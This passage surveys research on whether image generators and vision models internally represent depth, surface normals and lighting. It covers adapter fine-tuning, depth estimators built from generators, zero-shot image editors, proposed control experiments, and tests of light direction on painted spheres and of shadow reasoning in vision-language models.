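The same design would work for light direction, though this is a proposal with no results yet. The camera and objects would stay fixed while a lamp moved around them, and a linear readout would predict the lamp's horizontal angle φ from a frozen model's features. Subtracting each scene's average features over all lamp positions would remove the contribution of the objects and their paint. This matters because light changes DINOv2's features much less than texture does. The tester could then fit the remaining features as h̃(φ) ≈ W (cos φ, sin φ) and check whether the same W fits all scenes.

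The rival would need good measurements, such as which side of an object is brightest, the direction and length of each shadow, and the statistics of rough surfaces. Scientific American's *Digital Forensics* (2008) describes using the brightest side to expose faked photographs. In *Estimating Illumination Direction from Textured Images*, Varma and Zisserman use the statistics of rough surfaces to recover the horizontal angle of the light. This rival may be much harder to beat than Ding's, because a shadow on the floor points almost directly away from the lamp at any distance. Some scenes should therefore hide the shadows behind other objects, and some objects should have paint that is darker on one side, so that the brightest side is not always the lit one.

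Two sets of held-out lamps would avoid the overlap between position and elevation in Ding's data. One would span a 90° arc of horizontal angles at elevations used in fitting, and the other would span a band of elevations at horizontal angles used in fitting. Lamps close to overhead are unsuitable because they cast short shadows. An upright object's shadow is 1.7 times its height when the lamp is 30° above the horizon, but 0.18 times its height at 80°. Sial, Baldrich and colleagues (2020), in *Light Direction and Color Estimation from Single Image with Deep Regression*, trained a network to estimate light direction, and its error rose from 7.6° for low lights to 28.3° for those nearest the zenith.

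*VIDIT* (2020) contains 390 rendered scenes lit from eight compass directions but at a single elevation, so it could support only the test with a missing arc. The MIT multi-illumination dataset covers real rooms. Its flash bounces off walls and ceilings, as *A Dataset of Multi-Illumination Images in the Wild* (2019) explains, so the flash's angle is not the direction of the light. Sial and colleagues computed the direction from the highlight on a chrome sphere in each photograph. A tester would have to cover the spheres before running the model, since hiding them raised that team's mean error from 15.4° to 22.7°. The computed directions are less accurate for light from behind the scene, so those cases need caution.

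To intervene, the tester could take two pictures of one scene under different lamps and copy activations from one into the generation of the other. *PractiLight* (2025) did this in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that self-attention layers were the most closely associated with lighting. The tester could copy only the component in the fitted plane, first at the objects and then across the whole frame, to see whether that is enough to move the light. If it is, the shading on every object and the shadows on the floor should change to match the new lamp, while the paint stays the same.

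## Whether adapters and light fine-tuning reveal knowledge or teach it

Probes and StyleGAN's offsets don't change a network's weights. Researchers who change the weights slightly get much more accurate maps from image generators, even for real photographs, where the offsets were unreliable. But the extra training could have taught the generator to produce these maps. Several teams argue that light training only reveals what the generator had already learned. Whether they are right depends on how much a generator can learn through a small change to its weights.

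### A small addition to the weights

Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Lora*, trained adapters for generators of three types. An adapter (LoRA stands for "low-rank adaptation") adds a correction to a layer that multiplies its input a by a matrix of weights W. The output becomes

o = W a + W_u W_l a

Training changes W_u and W_l and leaves W frozen. If W has d₁ rows and d₂ columns, W_u is d₁ × r and W_l is r × d₂. The rank r is small, and Du and colleagues usually set it to 8. With r = 8, W_l computes eight weighted sums of the inputs, and W_u adds a weighted combination of those sums to each output. W_u starts at zero, so the model's behavior is initially unchanged. In a layer with 1,280 input and 1,280 output channels, W has about 1.6 million weights and the adapter has 20,480.

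In Stable Diffusion, the adapters go on the self-attention layers and on the cross-attention layers, which bring in the text prompt. In VQGAN, which builds a picture from a sequence of codes, they go on attention layers in the decoder. In StyleGAN, they go on the layers that turn the latent code w into a scaling factor for each channel. The Stable Diffusion adapters have 1.59 million weights, or 0.17% of the model's total. The StyleGAN2 adapters have about 140,000 weights, roughly 20 times as many numbers as an offset has.

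An offset d changes the output of one of StyleGAN's scaling layers by W d, which is the same for every scene, while an adapter changes it by W_u W_l w, which depends on the scene's code w. This difference matters more than the adapters' size because training can add a new rule for getting from the code to the map, which a fixed offset cannot contain. In an earlier version of their paper, Du and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 500 StyleGAN pictures, and the adapters cut the error in the normals by 34% on one measure and 50% on another.

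The training targets come from the same networks that guided the offset searches. For StyleGAN and VQGAN, training works like an offset search but adjusts the adapters instead of an offset. Stable Diffusion takes a photograph instead of a random code, along with a short prompt such as "surface normal", and is trained to output the map in a single pass.

In every case, the generator's own decoder outputs the map as it would an ordinary picture. A new decoder could learn to estimate depth by itself, making it impossible to tell how much the generator had contributed. Du and colleagues raise a similar objection to fine-tuning all the weights, since this produces a new model that may no longer be able to generate pictures. An adapter is easier to undo, because deleting W_u W_l restores the original model exactly.

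Although the adapted Stable Diffusion keeps its decoder, it makes its most accurate maps differently from the way it makes pictures. Ordinary generation starts from noise and takes many steps, while the adapted network converts a clean photograph in one step. When Du and colleagues used many steps, the maps were sharper but did not line up with the photograph. After they changed the network's input to correct this, the average error in the normals was still 23.7°, compared with 20.3° for the single step.

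### Adapters, probes and full fine-tuning

Du and colleagues trained adapters, linear probes and fully fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion on the same numbers of labelled photographs. They tested all three on DIODE, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes with measured depth. The table shows the mean angular error of the surface normals.

| Labelled photographs | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Adapter |
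|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 29.1° | 34.4° | 27.7° |
| 1,000 | 28.5° | 25.2° | 22.2° |
| 4,000 | 28.5° | 28.0° | 20.3° |
| 16,000 | 28.2° | 27.4° | 21.3° |

The adapter is 1.4° better than the probe with 250 labels and 8.2° better with 4,000. The probe hardly improves with more labels, presumably because 250 photographs are enough to fit its few weights. Du and colleagues infer that the information is spread through the network, so a probe that reads a single layer misses much of it. El Banani and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their probe combined several layers and got good normals from Stable Diffusion without changing any of its weights. However, an adapter also changes what the later layers compute, so some of the 8.2° advantage may come from a calculation that the original network never performed.

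The result for full fine-tuning is weak evidence of what the model knew. Full fine-tuning can make any change an adapter can, so its higher error cannot mean that it had less information. It probably overfitted, or the settings were poor. Its error rose from 25.2° to 28.0° when the number of labels quadrupled, which suggests unstable training. The paper gives only one figure per setting, with no spread across runs. The adapter's slight decline at 16,000 labels may be the same kind of noise.

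The adapters compare well with the networks that supplied their labels. Omnidata-v2 had a lower mean error on these photographs (18.9°) but a higher median (13.4° against the adapter's 12.5°), and ZoeDepth's depth error was 0.269 against the adapter's 0.205. The adapters had the advantage of training on photographs from the same collection, but one would not expect an adapter that only copied its teacher to beat it. Errors in the labels may average out, as they may have for the offsets.

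### Random weights, poor generators and DINOv2

To check that the adapters had not learned to estimate normals on their own, Du and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion's network random weights and trained the same adapters on it. It failed to produce usable normals, so the learned weights are necessary. But this control is easy to pass, because random frozen layers scramble the picture in ways the adapters' small corrections cannot repair. Almost any trained vision network would do better, whether or not it had learned about geometry. A more demanding control would use a generator trained on pictures that contain no scenes, such as fabric patterns or printed pages. If adapters on that network also reached an error of about 20°, general-purpose visual features would be enough to explain the result.

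Like the offsets, the adapters failed on StyleGAN-XL trained on ImageNet. The normals and depth maps showed rough shapes with little detail, and the albedo and shading maps were useless. Du and colleagues attribute this to the model's unrealistic pictures, which is reasonable, but a thousand kinds of object may also be too many for a small adapter, and the reference networks may be unreliable on malformed objects. The model's shading error was 0.0119, within the range of 0.0074 to 0.0125 for all the models tested, so the score can't be used to tell a failed shading map from a good one.

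If generators learn intrinsic images as a by-product of learning to generate pictures, better generators should yield better intrinsic images. Du and colleagues report this pattern in three generators trained on faces. They measure picture quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower for better generators.

| Generator | FID | Normals, mean error | Depth error | Albedo error | Shading error |
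|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | 9.6 | 20.0° | 0.182 | 0.0345 | 0.0106 |
| StyleGAN2 | 3.62 | 16.9° | 0.153 | 0.0283 | 0.0110 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.19 | 15.3° | 0.134 | 0.0287 | 0.0125 |

The link between image quality and accuracy holds for normals and depth. It is unclear for albedo and reversed for shading, where the worst generator scores best. Three models that differ in size and design are too few to establish a trend in either direction. A better comparison used three successive versions of Stable Diffusion and found that the normals improved along with the pictures. But longer or better training could also improve a network's features for tasks it was never trained on, so this result is consistent with fine-tuning either revealing knowledge or teaching it.

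The evidence about light is weaker than that about geometry. The albedo and shading scores measure agreement with Forsyth and Rock's network on generated pictures, and Du and colleagues don't report a residual or a test under changing light. They mention that albedo and shading usually needed about half as many training steps as normals and depth. This could be because the generators hold albedo and shading in a more accessible form, or because these maps already look much like the picture and so are easier to make. Scoring the unprocessed picture as a baseline would help to decide between these explanations.

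Du and colleagues also fitted adapters to DINOv2, with a new linear layer to turn its features into a map. The mean error for normals was 19.7°, against 20.3° for Stable Diffusion, and the depth errors were almost the same (0.209 and 0.205). DINOv2's maps were less smooth. DINOv2 never learned to generate pictures, so generators are not the only models that can produce accurate maps after a little training. That weakens the idea that models learn depth and normals because generating pictures requires them. DINOv2 may have learned geometry from its own training task, so the result does not show that the adapters taught it. In El Banani and colleagues' comparison of frozen models, DINOv2 had the lowest depth error.

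### Depth estimators built from generators

Other researchers fine-tune generators to get good depth maps, and their results show how much a trained generator contributes. *Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) introduced Marigold, a depth estimator made from Stable Diffusion, and credits its accuracy to what the generator had learned about scenes. *Marigold* (2025) describes the method, which keeps the original autoencoder and fine-tunes the whole denoising network. The autoencoder compresses both the photograph and its depth map, and the network learns to remove noise from the compressed depth map, with the compressed photograph as an additional input.

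In *Marigold V2*, Pavlovic, Wandel and colleagues (2026) replaced Stable Diffusion with Qwen-Image-Edit, a large model that edits pictures from written instructions. They trained adapters of rank 128 on a single graphics card and, in a second stage, also trained the autoencoder's decoder. The table compares both versions with Depth Anything V2, which starts from DINOv2. It shows the average error as a percentage of the true distance, after a correction for each picture's overall scale and shift.

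| Model | Training images | NYUv2 (rooms) | KITTI (streets) | ETH3D (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marigold | 74,000 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 6.5 |
| Marigold V2 | 74,000 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Depth Anything V2, small training set | 54,000 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 12.3 |
| Depth Anything V2, full training set | 62.6 million | 4.5 | 7.4 | 13.1 |

Marigold V2 was trained only on computer-rendered rooms and streets, yet it is very accurate on real photographs. It cannot have learned what real surfaces look like from the depth labels, so it must have learned that in its original training. This is good evidence that the pretrained weights matter, but it does not show whether they already represented depth or only features from which depth is easy to learn. With a similar number of labels, Depth Anything V2 did slightly better than the first Marigold on rooms and streets but much worse on ETH3D, so an image generator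 was not always the better starting point.

Pavlovic and colleagues also applied the same losses to three generators. The average error over five datasets was 7.5% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 4.9% for a small version of the newer generator FLUX.2, and 4.1% for Qwen-Image-Edit. Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a newer generator therefore cut the error by up to 45%. More depth training also reduced the error, which for Qwen-Image-Edit fell from 4.9% after 30,000 steps to 4.1% after 160,000.

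Some of Qwen-Image-Edit's advantage over Stable Diffusion may also come from earlier training on depth estimation. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), which describes the model that Qwen-Image-Edit builds on, lists depth estimation among the tasks used in training, alongside image editing and drawing a scene from a new viewpoint.

### Vision Banana

Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that fine-tuning reveals knowledge a model already has, based on a larger commercial model. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, they tuned Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, on its original training data mixed with a small share of examples from vision tasks. The resulting model, Vision Banana, answers a request for depth, normals or object outlines by generating a picture in a specified colour code, and a simple program converts the colours to numbers.

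For depth, the code first squeezes every distance d, in metres, into a number between 0 and 1:

f(d) = 1 − 1 / (1 + d/10)²

A surface 2 metres away gets the value 0.31, one at 10 metres gets 0.75 and one at 40 metres gets 0.96. This value sets a position on a path from black to white along the edges of the cube of possible colours. Drawing ordinary pictures doesn't require this code, so the tuning must have taught the model at least the code. The question is whether it also taught the model anything about distance.

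Averaged over four datasets, Vision Banana's predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for 92.9% of pixels, against 91.8% for Depth Anything 3, a specialised depth network. Its average error for surface normals was 18.9°, against 19.6° for Lotus-2, another generator fine-tuned for such maps. Both leads depend heavily on the indoor scenes of DIODE, where Vision Banana scored 91.7% against 83.8% for depth and had an error of 13.8° against 18.6° for normals. Lotus-2 had the lower error on all three of the other normals datasets, and Depth Anything 3 did better on two of the other three depth datasets. It is fairer to say that Vision Banana matches the specialists than that it beats them. That is still impressive for a general model that trained on no real depth measurements and receives no information about the camera.

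The tuning did not noticeably worsen image generation. Human judges preferred Vision Banana's pictures to the original model's in 53.5% of comparisons, and its edits in 47.8%. Gabeur and colleagues see the results as strong evidence that Nano Banana Pro already had the representations needed and that the tuning only made them usable.

The strength of the evidence depends on the tuning data, about which the paper discloses little. It says that the depth and normals examples came from rendering software, and that for the other tasks the team's own models labelled images from the web. It also says that no examples came from the benchmarks' training sets. It doesn't give the number of examples or the length of the tuning, and it describes the share of vision data only as a "very low ratio". Even a low ratio could mean many examples. If the mixture contained 100 million examples, 1% of it would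 be a million, more than 13 times Marigold's training set.

The tuned model's continued ability to generate images is weaker evidence than it seems that tuning revealed existing knowledge, because the tuning mixture included the original training data. A large network that still trains on an old task can learn a new one without losing the old one. Gabeur and colleagues also give no scores for Nano Banana Pro before the tuning, so their results don't show how much the tuning added.

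### Image editors without any tuning

The most direct way to find out what a generator can already do is to test it before tuning it. When Du and colleagues told InstructPix2Pix, an early editing model, to turn a photograph into a surface normal map, it returned almost the same photograph. Newer editors do much better. Liu, Lin and Chen (2026), in *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners*, gave similar instructions to three public editors without any training. Their only adjustment for normals was to try all 48 ways of ordering and flipping the three axes on five pictures and keep the best one.

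On photographs of rooms from NYUv2, the untuned editor FireRed-Image-Edit had a mean error of 17.7° for normals, about the same as Vision Banana's 17.8° and better than the 20.9° of a Marigold model fine-tuned for the task. Vision Banana had a lower median error, at 8.9° against 11.1°. Its lead in depth was larger, with a score of 0.948 against 0.822 for the best untuned editor, even though only the editors' maps were scaled and shifted to fit the true depth. At least some editors apparently don't need tuning to estimate normals well on average.

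A model can fail such a test for reasons unrelated to geometry. The third editor, LongCat-Image-Edit, had the best depth of any editor on these rooms but an error of 67.9° for normals. Liu and colleagues examined its normals and found that it often produced a stylised version of the photograph instead of using the colour code.

The choice of code also has a large effect on depth scores. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Let RGB Be the Language of Vision*, asked Qwen-Image-Edit for grey maps in which nearer surfaces are brighter. On street scenes from KITTI, the model scored 0.413 when they fitted brightness to distance and 0.901 when they fitted it to inverse distance. The scores differ because no scale and shift can convert a map that follows inverse distance to plain distance. Such a map uses most of its grey levels for nearby surfaces, since inverse distance falls by 0.1 between 5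 and 10 metres but by only 0.0125 between 40 and 80 metres.

This supports the view that tuning mostly reveals existing knowledge. If reading the same model's maps under a different convention can more than double its score, tuning could greatly improve the score by teaching only the right convention, without teaching any geometry.

But an editor that has not been fine-tuned for a task may still have been taught it during its original training. Liu and colleagues write that the three editors received no depth supervision, but the account of Qwen-Image's training contradicts this. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the editors' training data may already include depth maps and object masks, since the web contains many of them. Older generators are better subjects in this respect. A StyleGAN trained only on photographs of bedrooms gives less accurate depth maps, but its training data certainly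 contained none.

### How much a small adapter can teach

The main argument that adapters reveal knowledge rather than teach it is that they need few weights and few labels. Du and colleagues conclude from this that the information was easy to bring out, but both numbers are larger than they sound.

Even a single row of W_l can create a quantity that the model did not have. Suppose a layer has one channel h for a pixel's height in the frame and another channel t for how fine the texture looks at that pixel. Both tend to increase with distance, and a generator could use each of them for drawing without combining them. An adapter of rank 1 can compute 0.5h + 0.5t and add it to an output channel. If h is 0.6 and t is 0.8, the adapter adds 0.7, a rough estimate of depth that did not exist before. A linear probe could compute the same sum, but adapters in many layers can build on each other's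 results, with the network's nonlinear steps in between, and so assemble much more elaborate estimates.

Each labelled photograph also contains far more than one label. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses a map of 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, so 250 photographs supply about 4.1 million target values for 1.59 million trainable weights. Neighbouring values are closely related, so the effective number of independent values is much smaller, though still well above 250. The labels came from Omnidata-v2, a model trained on more than 12 million labelled examples. Its predictions are probably easier to learn from than raw measurements, which have gaps and noise.

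The way accuracy grows with the number of labels is harder to interpret. A few hundred photographs should be enough for an adapter to learn which colours stand for which directions, yet the error fell by a further 7.4° between 250 and 4,000 photographs. This suggests that the adapter was learning more than the colour code. However, the information may already be in the model but spread over many layers, so that finding all of it takes examples too. The improvement stopped at 4,000 photographs, but this is weak evidence that the adapter had extracted all the information already in the model, because the labels themselves had a mean error of 18.9° and an adapter that imitates them has little room to improve beyond 20.3°.

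Training can also do both. A generator might represent nearby depth accurately and distant depth hardly at all, or represent surface normals for walls and floors but not for curved objects. Training would then reveal the part it already represented and teach the rest. An experiment can measure how much of this information the generator had before training.

### Comparing depth with a useless target

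One such experiment would train the same adapters on a target that lines up with the image but would not help a generator produce it. Control tasks for probes use the same idea. The arbitrary grey level for each kind of object, proposed earlier for StyleGAN, could serve as a first target, but it may be too easy because generators represent object categories well. A harder target would be a map in which each pixel's brightness shows how many separate objects lie to its left in the same row. Like depth, this count depends on the content of the scene, but it would not help a generator draw the scene.

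Depth and the control target might differ in difficulty, so the tester should also train a network from scratch on each. Let n_scratch be the number of labelled pictures that this network needs to reach a chosen accuracy, and n_adapter the number that the adapted generator needs. Then

saving = n_scratch / n_adapter

measures how much the generator's earlier training helped. Suppose a network trained from scratch needs a million pictures for either target. If the adapted generator needs 1,000 for depth and 100,000 for counting objects, the savings are 1,000 and 10, and the generator must have been much closer to computing depth than to computing an arbitrary property of the scene. If it needs about 1,000 for both, its features make many new tasks easy, and the depth result is no evidence of anything specific to depth.

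The tester should plot error against the number of labels for both targets rather than measure it at a single label count, because the adapter and the probe in Du and colleagues' experiment had nearly equal errors at 250 labels but very different errors at 4,000. Vision Banana would be an interesting model to test because its colour code for depth is already an arbitrary transformation of distance. Gabeur and colleagues report only its final accuracy, not how many examples it needed to learn the code.

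Even a large saving for depth would not show that the generator uses depth when it makes a picture. Du and colleagues say it remains unclear how the models use this information during generation. Their adapters could help test this. In each layer, the rows of W_l identify the eight directions in activation space from which the adapter reads. An experimenter could remove the adapter, delete those directions from the original model's activations while it generates pictures, and check whether perspective and overlap become inconsistent. Deleting other directions with the same variance would serve as a control, as in Ding's experiment on viewing direction. The deletion should cover the early denoising steps, which settle the layout, and the late ones, when the activations are most similar to those from the clean photographs used to train the adapters.

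## Light direction, shadows and perspective in what models produce

A generator can represent depth accurately and still draw a shadow in the wrong place. To draw a chair's shadow, it has to combine the direction of the light with the shapes of the chair and the floor. Probes, offsets and adapters test whether a model has this kind of information, but testing whether the information affects its pictures requires measuring the pictures. Even a correct picture doesn't prove that the model represents the light, because it might have copied the shadow's direction from another shadow nearby.

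### Telling generated pictures apart by their geometry

*Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022) examined 3D structures, shadows and reflections in images from DALL·E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, and found geometric errors that were not always obvious to the eye. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023), Sarkar, Mai and colleagues automated the check by training three classifiers to tell generated pictures from photographs without using the pixels themselves. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only the straight lines in the picture, and the third only a map of how each pixel lies relative to the horizon and the vanishing points.

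The team tested these classifiers on pictures that an ordinary pixel-based classifier could not sort, so that they could not rely on odd textures. On indoor scenes where the pixel classifier scored 0.51 (guessing gives 0.5), the line classifier scored 0.82. Across all the tests, scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.97. Classifiers trained on one generator's pictures also worked on pictures from four other generators, but not on DeepFloyd's, so generators do not all make the same errors.

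Sarkar and colleagues knew of evidence that depth, normals and albedo can be read out of generators, but they concluded that generators cannot fully turn this "understanding" into accurate geometry. However, a classifier could tell generated pictures from photographs by differences that are not errors. For example, if a generator drew fewer shadows than photographs usually contain, the classifier could learn to count them. The team found that simple statistics of the shadows and lines identified generated pictures better than chance, but less well than the trained classifiers did. Heat maps showed that the areas influencing the classifiers often contained real mistakes, such as two chairs whose shadows imply different lamps, but these examples do not show how common such mistakes are.

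Perspective errors have persisted in later models. *ControlVP* (2025) reports that parallel lines in generated buildings often fail to meet at a common vanishing point. *IMAGINE-E* (2025) rated the perspective of most of the six generators it tested as excellent, but it based this rating on how the pictures looked. People are poor at noticing such errors, so a test of geometry needs measurements.

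### Spheres as light meters

Measuring the light in a picture is easiest on an object of known shape. If a sphere appears as a circle with centre (c_x, c_y) and radius r, the surface normal at the pixel (x, y) is

n = (x − c_x, y − c_y, √(r² − (x − c_x)² − (y − c_y)²)) / r

A tester can therefore compare brightness with surface direction at thousands of points without having to estimate the shape.

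*Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (Farid, 2022) measured the lighting in DALL·E 2 images. Farid generated 50 pictures of a concrete sphere in a garden, found 50 photographs of the same subject, and fitted nine spherical-harmonic coefficients to the lighting on each sphere. The typical lighting was similar in the two groups, with an R² of 0.80 between their median coefficients. Farid then generated ten gardens with several spheres each and compared five spheres within every picture. Under distant light, the coefficients should match across spheres in the same picture, but the R² was only 0.54 to 0.69.

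The lighting estimates differed most for light from in front of or behind the spheres. The method may cause some of this difference, because a picture shows only the half of a sphere that faces the camera, which gives little information about front and back lighting. An invented garden also has no true lighting, so Farid could test whether the estimates from different spheres agreed, but not whether any of them was right.

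*Shedding Light*, by Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, avoids this problem by using real photographs. Each picture in the MIT multi-illumination dataset contains a matte grey sphere and a chrome one. The team covered both with flat grey discs and asked 16 image generators and editors to paint two matte grey spheres in their place, shaded to match the room's lighting. They discarded painted spheres that were misshapen, cut off or unshaded. The real grey sphere is slightly glossy, so its highlight served as the reference for light direction. After filtering, they had 23,023 photographs of 1,006 rooms, though they could test some commercial models on only part of this set.

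### How the fit separates light from paint

To find the light's direction on a painted sphere, Giroux and colleagues adjust a computer-rendered sphere until its pixels match the painted ones as closely as possible. Without its refinements, the rendered brightness is

I = a (E₀ + E₁ max(0, n · ℓ)) + gloss

where a is the sphere's albedo, E₀ the even background light, E₁ the strength of the main light and ℓ its direction. This is Barrow and Tenenbaum's equation for sunlight and skylight with gloss added.

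The fit is a small image decomposition in which the shape already gives the normals. The method also assumes one albedo for the whole sphere, so gradual changes in brightness cannot come from paint. The fit cannot determine the light's strength, because a darker sphere under proportionally stronger light would look the same. The team therefore takes only the light's direction from the fit and measures its colour separately, assuming the sphere is grey.

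Models sometimes paint a shiny sphere despite the instructions, and the highlight on a shiny sphere is in a different place from the brightest point on a matte one. If the light comes from 40° to one side of the camera, a matte sphere is brightest where its surface faces the light, 64% of the way from the centre of the disc to its edge. The highlight appears where the surface faces halfway between the light and the camera, 34% of the way out. A tester who mistook the highlight for matte shading would put the light at 20° instead of 40°. The rendered sphere can be matte or shiny, which reduces the risk of this mistake.

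On rendered spheres with known lighting, the fit's median error was 2.55°. On the real grey spheres in the photographs, its estimate differed from the reference by a median of 9.35°, perhaps because of reflections from nearby surfaces, extra light sources and mistakes in the reference itself. Giroux and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound on the measurement error. A model could therefore reproduce the real sphere perfectly and still have an error of about 9°.

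### The errors of sixteen models

The table shows half of the models, including the best two and the worst three.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Median error in light direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Fill | November 2024 | 11.9 billion | 11.4° |
| Z-Image Turbo | November 2025 | 6.2 billion | 11.9° |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | January 2026 | 9.1 billion | 15.7° |
| FLUX.2 dev | November 2025 | 32.2 billion | 15.8° |
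| FLUX.2 klein 4B | January 2026 | 3.9 billion | 16.7° |
| HiDream | July 2025 | 17.1 billion | 24.8° |
| Hunyuan 2.1 | September 2025 | 17.4 billion | 28.2° |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | October 2024 | 8.1 billion | 34.8° |

FLUX.1 Fill's score is only 2° above what a perfect copy would get. If the model's error and the measurement error are independent and combine as squares, the model's own error is about √(11.4² − 9.35²) = 6.5°. This estimate is rough because medians do not combine exactly this way. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the measurement error makes almost no difference.

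Accuracy did not improve with release date or size. The best model is one of the older ones, and all three FLUX.2 models do worse than FLUX.1 Fill. But in Pavlovic and colleagues' experiments, newer generators gave much better depth maps after fine-tuning. The two studies measured different properties in different models, but together they suggest that newer generators can yield better depth maps without producing more accurate lighting. Giroux and colleagues suspect that developers train for attractive pictures rather than correct lighting. Earlier studies of human vision found that people start to notice inconsistent lighting at errors of roughly 30° to 40°, so people would miss most of the models' mistakes.

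The models also tend to paint light that comes from too near the camera's direction. Excluding the three worst models, the median error was 11.5° for light from the front and 11.9° for light from above, but 20° to 23° for light from the left or right and 41.9° for light from above and behind. A straight line fitted to predict the true horizontal angle from the painted one had a median slope of 1.79 across models, so a light painted 20° to the side corresponds on average to a true light about 36° to the side. Random errors in the painted angles would push the slope below 1, so a slope this high must come from a systematic bias. The fit could contribute to that bias, and plotting the real spheres in the same way would show by how much.

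Even so, the models must be using the photograph when they light the spheres. If "left" begins 45° from the front, as the 90° width of the categories suggests, a model that always lit its spheres from the front would be wrong by more than 30° on every picture in that category. The models' median errors are well below that.

The filtering makes the ranking harder to interpret, because Hunyuan 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 often failed to paint a usable sphere and so were scored on fewer rooms. Giroux and colleagues found that the number of spheres hardly affects a model's average, but that doesn't correct for differences in which rooms were kept. Comparing models only on rooms where all of them succeeded would be fairer. The overall order doesn't seem to depend on the fit, because the team got nearly the same ranking when they compared the pattern of brightness on each painted sphere directly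 with the real one.

### Local appearance or the light in the room

A model might shade a sphere correctly just by matching its surroundings, without estimating the light in the room. If the wall behind the sphere is bright on the left, making the sphere bright on the left will often be right.

Colour is the easiest property to match in this way, and all 16 models had fairly small colour errors. HiDream was comparatively good at colour but still poor at direction. Giroux and colleagues also argue that the models understand how light varies across a room. They measured the angle between the light directions on the two painted spheres, did the same for the two real spheres, and subtracted one angle from the other. The median difference was 5° or less for 12 of the 16 models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 exaggerated the variation by 13.3°, while Stable Diffusion 2 underestimated it by 7.3°.

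This result is weaker than it looks. The differences can be positive or negative, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the true angles in two rooms are 10° and 30°, and a model produces 30° and 10°. The differences are +20° and −20°, so their median is 0 even though the model was wrong in both rooms. The team also points out that the angle between the spheres can be correct when both light directions are wrong. Matching local appearance alone would produce different lighting in different places, because the surroundings differ.

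A tester could separate the explanations by giving the model only a small crop around the covered sphere. If FLUX.1 Fill's error stayed near 11°, the nearby surfaces would be enough to explain its success. If the error rose sharply, the model must have been using more distant parts of the room. The opposite test would keep the sphere's surroundings unchanged while altering the lamp and the shadows elsewhere.

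The models did much worse at controlling albedo. When Giroux and colleagues specified the sphere's albedo in the prompt, the brightness of the generated spheres did not change significantly. They conclude that the models have trouble resolving the ambiguity between light and albedo. But the models may not have learned what the word means, since captions rarely mention albedo. Asking for a charcoal sphere and a white one would be a fairer test, especially next to a surface of known albedo. Without such a test, the direction results show only that models get the pattern of light on a sphere roughly right, which a model could do without separating the strength of the light from the sphere's albedo.

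### Depth from a small camera movement

One can also measure depth from a model's output without painting anything into the scene. Lee, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Unified 3D Scene Understanding Through Physical World Modeling*, built a model that predicts how each part of a picture will move when the camera shifts. Near surfaces move more than far ones. If the camera shifts by a distance t parallel to the picture, and its focal length is f pixels, a point at depth Z moves by

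f t / Z

pixels. With a focal length of 500 pixels and a shift of 10 centimetres, a table 2 metres away moves 25 pixels and a wall 10 metres away moves 5. Dividing 1 by the predicted movement therefore gives a depth map up to an unknown scale, with no probe and no depth labels. In practice, Lee and colleagues found that a simple downward shift works well.

Their model trained on camera positions and the movement of pixels between video frames, so this test is close to its training task. For an ordinary generator, a tester could request the same scene from a slightly different position and measure the movement between the two pictures. If the depths calculated from that movement matched those that a probe reads from the activations, the probe's map would at least describe the geometry shown in the pictures.

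### Reading a shadow and inferring one

Vision-language models produce text rather than images, so researchers test them with questions. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada and colleagues, 2026) introduced ShadowBench, which tests models on the direction of a single shadow in three ways. The team compared photographs of each scene with and without an object to isolate the object's shadow. They then made three versions of each of 458 scenes: one with the correct shadow, one with no shadow, and one with the object and its shadow mirrored but the background unchanged.

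In the reading task, the model receives the correct version and has to identify which way the shadow points. In the inference task, it receives the version without a shadow and has to predict where the shadow would fall. In the validity task, it receives the correct and mirrored versions side by side and has to pick the physically right one. The team presents each pair in both orders, so a model that always picks the left picture scores 50%. All scores average the accuracy for each possible answer, so a model gains nothing by always giving the most common one. For comparison, three students answered the questions on 80 scenes per task.

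| | Read, 2 options | Read, 3 options | Infer, 3 options | Pick the correct picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92.4% | 88.6% | 50.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.1% | 81.7% | 46.4% | 54.1% |
| Average of open models | 74.7% | 61.2% | 35.6% | 51.4% |
| Humans | 97.6% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 90.9% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Gemini-3.1-pro scores 38 points lower on the three-option task without the shadow than on the one with it. Humans score less than 8 points lower. Morita and colleagues tested the commercial models in June 2026, so the gap may have changed since.

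The open models' low inference scores reflect a systematic bias rather than random guessing. Fourteen of the 19 gave the same direction for at least 80% of the scenes. Gemma-4-26B, for example, mostly answered "right". It was correct on 93% of the scenes where the shadow should fall to the right, but on only 10% of those where it should fall to the left. Neither reordering the options nor asking the models to reason step by step helped.

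In the validity task, Gemini-3.1-pro was correct in both orders for 45.5% of the pairs, against 25% for random guessing, so it was using the pictures to some extent. The open models were sensitive to whether a shadow was present, choosing a picture with a shadow over one without in about 80% of cases, but they could not distinguish correct shadow directions from incorrect ones.

Models can score better on tests like these by detecting signs of editing rather than physical errors. When Morita and colleagues rotated only the shadow, the open models picked the correct picture 64.0% of the time, apparently because the rotated shadow no longer fitted the object's shape. The models' score fell to 52.3% after an image editor redrew the shadows and human reviewers removed the flawed pictures.

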